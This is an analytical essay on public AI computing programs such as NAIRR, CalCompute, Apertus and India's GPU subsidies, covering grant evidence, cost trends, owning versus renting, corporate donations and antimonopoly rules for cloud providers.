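Public machines have produced at least one sizable language model. Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center released Apertus in 2025 with open weights and open training data, so any startup or laboratory can build on it. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the frontier threshold.

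A researcher with a small cluster still can't find out how a behavior emerges during a frontier model's training, or whether a new safety method works at that scale. Studies of small models suggest answers, but only someone with a large cluster can check them.

### Do grants of computing time work?

No published study appears to have measured how NAIRR's grants of computing time affected research output, or whether they led anyone to start a company. NSF's account of the first two years counts participants, describes promising projects, and reports that many teams could not easily have done the work otherwise. That is plausible, but the account doesn't compare these teams with similar ones that were turned down, some of which may have found computing time elsewhere.

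The closest evidence on how computing power affects research output comes from older supercomputers. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon et al., 2015) compared American university departments with and without a powerful machine on campus. Departments of chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology produced more research from the same resources if they had one, but computer science departments did not. This is discouraging for a program aimed at AI, but the data predate computer scientists' need for large clusters to train neural networks, so the result could easily be different now.

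There is good evidence that cash grants help startups. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared small firms that ranked just above and just below the cutoff in a Department of Energy grant competition. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent. At October 2026 list prices, the same money would buy about 38,000 H100-hours. That computing time would probably help most firms less, because it is less flexible than cash.

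Cheaper computing seems to encourage new firms. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that after Amazon began renting out computers in 2006, investors in the kinds of business that benefited started backing more young and inexperienced founders with small initial sums. But that change came from a private company lowering costs for everybody, and no public program has nearly the same effect.

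NSF could cheaply learn much about how access to NAIRR's computing affects what researchers produce. When NAIRR has more good proposals than it has chips to support, it could choose among them by lottery and, two years later, compare the winners' publications, models and companies with the losers'. CalCompute's planners could write the same test into their rules before the program opens.

### Falling costs and a moving frontier

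A small public program gets more useful every year if the cost of a given result keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a set of tests that costs $1 million today will cost about $6,000 in two years.

The estimate covers the cost of using a trained model. The cost of training one falls more slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. Cheaper chips used to add to these savings, but rising chip rents worked against them in 2026.

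Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest AI data center has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would probably spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. NAIRR's $30 million a year would cover less than half an hour of the 2026 spending. Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On average, those shipments added as much computing power every two or three hours as all of NAIRR's university machines have.

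A short formula shows how the two trends combine. Suppose a leading company spends F on a project, a public program can spend B, and the cost of the same result falls by a factor of d each year. The public program can afford that result after:

ln(F/B) ÷ ln(d) years

If the company spends 100 times as much as the public program, the program can match its result after 1.8 years if costs fall 13-fold a year, or after 4.2 years if they fall threefold. If the company then doubles its spending on its next project while the public budget stays the same, the wait for that project's result grows by about three months in the first case and almost eight in the second. A program with a fixed budget can therefore fall further behind even though falling costs let it do more each year.

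The delay matters more to some users than to others. A team that wants to recognize crop pests loses little by using two-year-old methods. Safety researchers lose more, because they need to study dangerous abilities while those abilities are new. A startup that hopes to sell a frontier model loses the most, because by the time public programs supply enough computing to build its planned model, customers will be able to get something better from a large company, probably at a lower price.

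## Who owns the machines behind public computing

A government can provide public computing power by buying and running its own machines, renting time from cloud companies, or handing out credits that companies donate. When it rents time or relies on donated credits, its suppliers include the large companies whose power CalCompute's sponsors want to reduce. To some extent, this is also true when it buys machines.

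In *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt University law professor who studies monopolies, and Karun Parek compared programs in eight countries and the European Union. They reserve the term "public option" for services that government both pays for and runs, such as a Japanese cluster that serves companies as well as public researchers. They describe Empire AI as "networked collaboration" because New York supplies money and lets the universities make the technical decisions. They class the NAIRR pilot as "outsourced provision", in which government gets computing from private firms. That label fits the donated credits better than the university supercomputers.

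### Owning, renting and accepting donations

A government that buys a cluster pays most of the cost at the start, mainly to chip designers and server makers, and then pays for electricity and staff. The government decides who may use the machine and for what. The machine remains after the original grant runs out, but it ages. In September 2025, the list of NAIRR resources that Michael and Middelkoop presented to applicants still included 472 of Nvidia's V100 chips, a design from 2017.

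India's government rents GPUs for its AI program from private companies. Sitaraman and Parek report that ten companies bid to supply more than 18,000 of them. The companies keep the machines and offer approved users discounted rates for the first 36 months. After that, the government has no chips and must negotiate again. The government gives work to the lowest bidders first, which led to complaints that companies would offer chips near the end of their useful lives. Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, as saying that the government had in effect "underwritten the market".

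Whether owning is cheaper depends on how busy the machines are. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 to install and $2,500 a year in electricity, the round figures used earlier for CalCompute, and lasts four years. That is $60,000 for 35,040 hours. If the chip is busy for a fraction u of that time, each useful hour costs:

$60,000 ÷ (35,040 × u) ≈ $1.71 ÷ u

At Lambda's October 2026 price of $3.99 an hour, owning a chip is cheaper than renting one if it is busy more than 43 percent of the time. At the one-year contract price of $2.35 from March 2026, the threshold is 73 percent. Staff costs would raise both figures. A national machine with a queue of applicants can stay that busy, but a cluster that one department uses mainly before conference deadlines probably can't.

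Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) found a larger advantage, calculating that federal computing in continuous use cost about a seventh as much as subsidized commercial credits. Even at Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour, the formula above makes commercial computing only about three and a half times as expensive, so the sevenfold figure is doubtful for 2026.

Commercial cloud pricing also suits researchers poorly. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) points out that scientists have short-lived funding and work in bursts, while the pricing suits businesses that run services continuously and commit to them for years. A public program could get around this by signing a long contract and dividing the computing hours among many teams, roughly as India does.

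Donated credits cost the government almost nothing and arrive quickly. But the donor chooses the amount, the hardware and often the kind of user, and the government owns no machine when the credits expire. The public information service that asked NAIRR for a year of OpenAI credit, for example, would then have to pay OpenAI, find another donor, or move its software to a different model.

### The argument that public computing helps the incumbents

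AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study technology's effects on society, asked the NAIRR task force in October 2021 to drop the idea of shared computing. They argued that a program meant to "democratize" AI would "expand and entrench" the control of a handful of companies. In their view, recent progress in AI rested on computing power and data that only those companies had in quantity. No independent institution could build anything comparable in the short or medium term, so the government would end up licensing these resources from them. Public money would then flow to the companies, a generation of researchers would learn to work with their tools, and the companies would become harder to regulate.

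They supported this with statements by NAIRR's own advocates. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, had told the magazine Science that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. A national security commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recommended public-private partnerships to avoid the start-up costs of a government data center. AI Now and Data & Society wanted the money spent on scholarships, social research on AI's harms, and ways for the public to influence how AI is used.

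Sitaraman accepts most of this diagnosis but wants government to build more computing. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that NAIRR should be "a true public option" instead of a contract to buy computing from the dominant cloud providers. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman compares the danger to defense procurement, where a shortage of competing contractors can raise prices and cause delays. Sitaraman and Parek add that an agency that always hires others to run its computers gradually loses the ability to judge what it is buying and to regulate the sellers.

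NAIRR's designers worried instead about unequal access to computing, which the NAIRR Task Force (2023) said narrowed the range of people and ideas in AI and so contributed to biased systems. On this view, building nothing would also favor the large companies, since their employees would remain the only people able to do certain research. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford blueprint that preceded NAIRR, told Stanford HAI that AI research needed rebalancing toward long-term, academic and non-commercial work.

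The designers did not plan to rely on cloud companies indefinitely either. According to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021), the Stanford blueprint proposed subsidizing commercial cloud services at first, because that was quick, while also investing in public machines. The task force wrote that NAIRR "must primarily be sustained through Federal investment" and should include at least one large supercomputer for machine learning. Narechania and Sitaraman, who quote the plan, complain that it left open whether a public body would run that machine. The critics had some reason to suspect industry influence, since Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business, sat on the task force.

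Later events have weakened parts of both positions. Etchemendy expected public machines to lose their value fast, but the price of renting an H100 rose between late 2025 and late 2026, so a university that bought some in 2024 made a good investment. AI Now and Data & Society saw no plausible way for institutions independent of the large technology companies to build computing on the necessary scale, but the University of Texas has since opened Horizon, which has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Horizon is far too small for a frontier AI company, but NAIRR's users rarely need as much computing as such a company does.

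The financial version of the argument, that NAIRR would enrich cloud companies, is also hard to sustain because the sums are so small. The task force's plan would have cost about $440 million a year, while customers spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even if every dollar of the plan had gone to cloud companies, it would have added less than a tenth of 1 percent to their annual sales. That is too little to make them noticeably richer or to make them cut prices.

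India's much larger relative commitment is a better test of whether renting entrenches incumbents. Das (2025), in *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms*, reported that the government had procured over 34,000 GPUs and that domestic providers, including Reliance Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, accounted for most of them and were growing as a result. This money strengthened challengers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it also went to some of India's most powerful business groups. The effect of renting therefore depends a good deal on whom the government rents from and on whether one considers the world market or the national one.

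The remaining part of the 2021 argument is that a government which depends on a company's computers will hesitate to regulate the company. This is plausible, but neither AI Now and Data & Society nor Sitaraman and his co-authors measured it.

### What companies gave NAIRR, and on what terms

NAIRR's corporate partners gave computing, software and advice, and several restricted who could use it. The main pledges appear on NSF's program page:

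| Partner | Pledge | Conditions or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, of which $24 million is computing | Time on Nvidia's own cloud platform, with its software tools; also licenses and training |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | Microsoft's Azure cloud only |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on safety, evaluations and social effects |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access | Historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
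| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model | Ten researchers working on climate change |
| Amazon | Cloud credits | At least 20 research projects |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | Research projects generally |

Some of these conditions serve the public well. OpenAI's larger gift supports outsiders who look for problems with AI models, including its own. Anthropic's gift is less useful in that respect, because a climate researcher who uses Claude isn't testing it. Microsoft says it prefers projects for its larger machines that can start immediately and use the GPUs fully. This preference avoids waste, but it favors experienced teams over the newcomers NAIRR was meant to bring in.

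Companies also help decide which resources each project gets. After reviewers approve a proposal, a committee with a representative from every provider matches it to a machine or service, according to Michael and Middelkoop. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. This option might appeal to a researcher who plans to expose a flaw in Microsoft's products. Some companies also offer closer collaborations, which have their own deadlines and review. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that security and privacy protections vary by provider, so a team with sensitive data has to check each one.

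NSF has not published what share of NAIRR's computing time comes from companies, and the private share of the program depends on how it is measured. By Sitaraman and Parek's count, private firms supplied 16 of the 36 types of resource in the catalog in November 2024. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported at the launch that federal agencies and the private sector would each contribute tens of millions of dollars over two years. The private pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, with 87 percent coming from Nvidia and Microsoft.

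Nvidia and Microsoft may have pledged more computing time than the universities supplied. Their $44 million of cloud computing would buy 5.5 million H100-hours even at a high price of $8 an hour. NAIRR's university machines could provide about 17.5 million H100-hours a year if they served nobody else. If NAIRR projects get roughly a tenth of that, as they seem to on the two Illinois machines, the universities' supply over two years is 3.5 million. On those assumptions, the two companies pledged about 60 percent of the combined total. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the Summit supercomputer, and researchers may not have used all the credits.

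The weakness of the arrangement showed in September 2025, twenty months after the launch, when Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud offers were all on pause, possibly because the companies had handed out everything they had promised. Applicants that month could still ask for time at San Diego or Pittsburgh but not on the platform of NAIRR's largest corporate donor. NAIRR's new operations center can't use its award to buy replacements for the paused offers.

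### "Fully owned and hosted"

SB 53's requirement that CalCompute include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" reads like a response to this kind of criticism. It rules out a program that only resells Amazon's machines or hands out donated credits. The evidence that the sponsors had the antimonopoly argument in mind is circumstantial but fairly good. In a CalMatters commentary, Natalie Foster called for a network that was "publicly funded, publicly run" and recommended Sitaraman's work. Her organization, the Economic Security Project, also co-hosted the conference that produced Sitaraman and Parek's paper, in which they thank Teri Olle, whose group sponsored SB 53 and SB 1047. The phrase "fully owned and hosted" can't have come from the paper, because it was already in SB 1047.

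Owning its machines would keep CalCompute's money away from the big cloud companies, but much of it would still go to Nvidia. NAIRR relies heavily on Nvidia. Michael and Middelkoop's list gives numbers for about 3,900 AI chips on federally supported machines, and Nvidia designed roughly nine in ten of them. Researchers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that a public cluster can increase competition in cloud services while locking in a dominant chip supplier.

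Britain tried to avoid this. The designers of Dawn, the Cambridge machine, chose Intel chips partly because Intel's programming tools are open source and can run on other companies' hardware. But Isambard-AI in Bristol, which is several times more powerful, uses Nvidia chips. California could also split its purchases between chipmakers, but researchers would then have to adapt their code.

How much this matters depends on which incumbents one is worried about. Nvidia sells to small cloud companies as well as large ones, so buying its chips doesn't help Amazon against a challenger. But a publicly owned cluster is still another Nvidia customer, so it doesn't help someone whose main complaint is the price of chips.

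The consortium's report may also propose partnerships with private bodies, as long as it explains how they fit the law's ownership requirement. The university could own the machines while a contractor installed them, maintained them and wrote the software that assigns jobs. If the contractor then left, the university might be unable to operate its own cluster. The best protection is the requirement for CalCompute to have expert staff, provided that they work for the university. The law specifies only what CalCompute must include, so the consortium could also recommend adding commercial credits alongside the public machines.

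Private donations could also give companies influence over CalCompute. If the University of California hosts it, the law lets the university accept donations and does not exclude cloud or AI companies as donors. A gift of chips is much safer than a gift of credits, because the university would own the chips and the donor couldn't pause them. But a university that hopes for another donation in four years, when the chips need replacing, has a reason to keep the donor happy. Limiting the share of the cluster that any one company may supply, and barring companies from seeing applications for time on it, would reduce the risk at little expense.

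### Rules that act on the market directly

A public cluster adds a supplier to the market but leaves existing suppliers free to behave as before. Narechania and Sitaraman recommend public options alongside rules like those American law has long applied to railroads, telephone companies and other networks.

The most drastic option is structural separation, which forbids a company to own both a network and the businesses that depend on it. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they would not favor their own freight. Applied to AI, the rule would stop a cloud company from also developing models. A milder alternative is nondiscrimination, which lets the company do both but requires it to accept all customers and charge everyone the same published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best because it is harder to enforce.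 A regulator can easily see whether Google owns an AI laboratory, but would have to audit many transactions to see whether Google favors that laboratory over its rivals. They also suggest interoperability rules, which would make it easier to move work from one cloud to another.

Favoritism by a cloud company could matter far more to a challenger than any grant of computing time. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. If the company charged its own laboratory $2 an hour and a competing startup $4, the run would cost the laboratory $138 million and the startup $276 million. The difference is more than four years of NAIRR's budget line. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, the internal price may be only bookkeeping, since every hour the laboratory uses is an hour the company can't rent out. But scarcity also makes it more tempting for the company to make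 competitors wait, and a nondiscrimination rule would cover that too.

The main argument against such rules is that they could discourage investment. In a 2004 case about telephone networks, the Supreme Court observed that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage may give both the company and its rivals less reason to build such assets. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, partly to train their own models, and separation might make some of those projects unattractive. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that a separated cloud company would have to compete by improving its cloud. They are more cautious about separating chips from cloud services, because they think a single owner of both might bring benefits.

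Separation has also become more complicated since they wrote, because SpaceX and Anthropic, which both develop frontier models, are now among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure. A strict separation rule would push them out of that market, which might leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google with less competition in the short run. A nondiscrimination rule would let SpaceX and Anthropic keep selling cloud infrastructure.

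Neither rule would help the people NAIRR mostly serves. If a university laboratory can't afford $4 an hour, charging Google's own researchers the same price doesn't help it. A strict equal-price rule might also prohibit academic discounts unless legislators wrote an exception. Public computing suits users who can't pay, while market rules suit companies that can pay but fear unfair treatment, including most of the startups in the entrenchment argument.

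Wiener's first draft of SB 1047 offered something to both groups by combining the public cluster with the uniform pricing rule, which the Legislature later removed.
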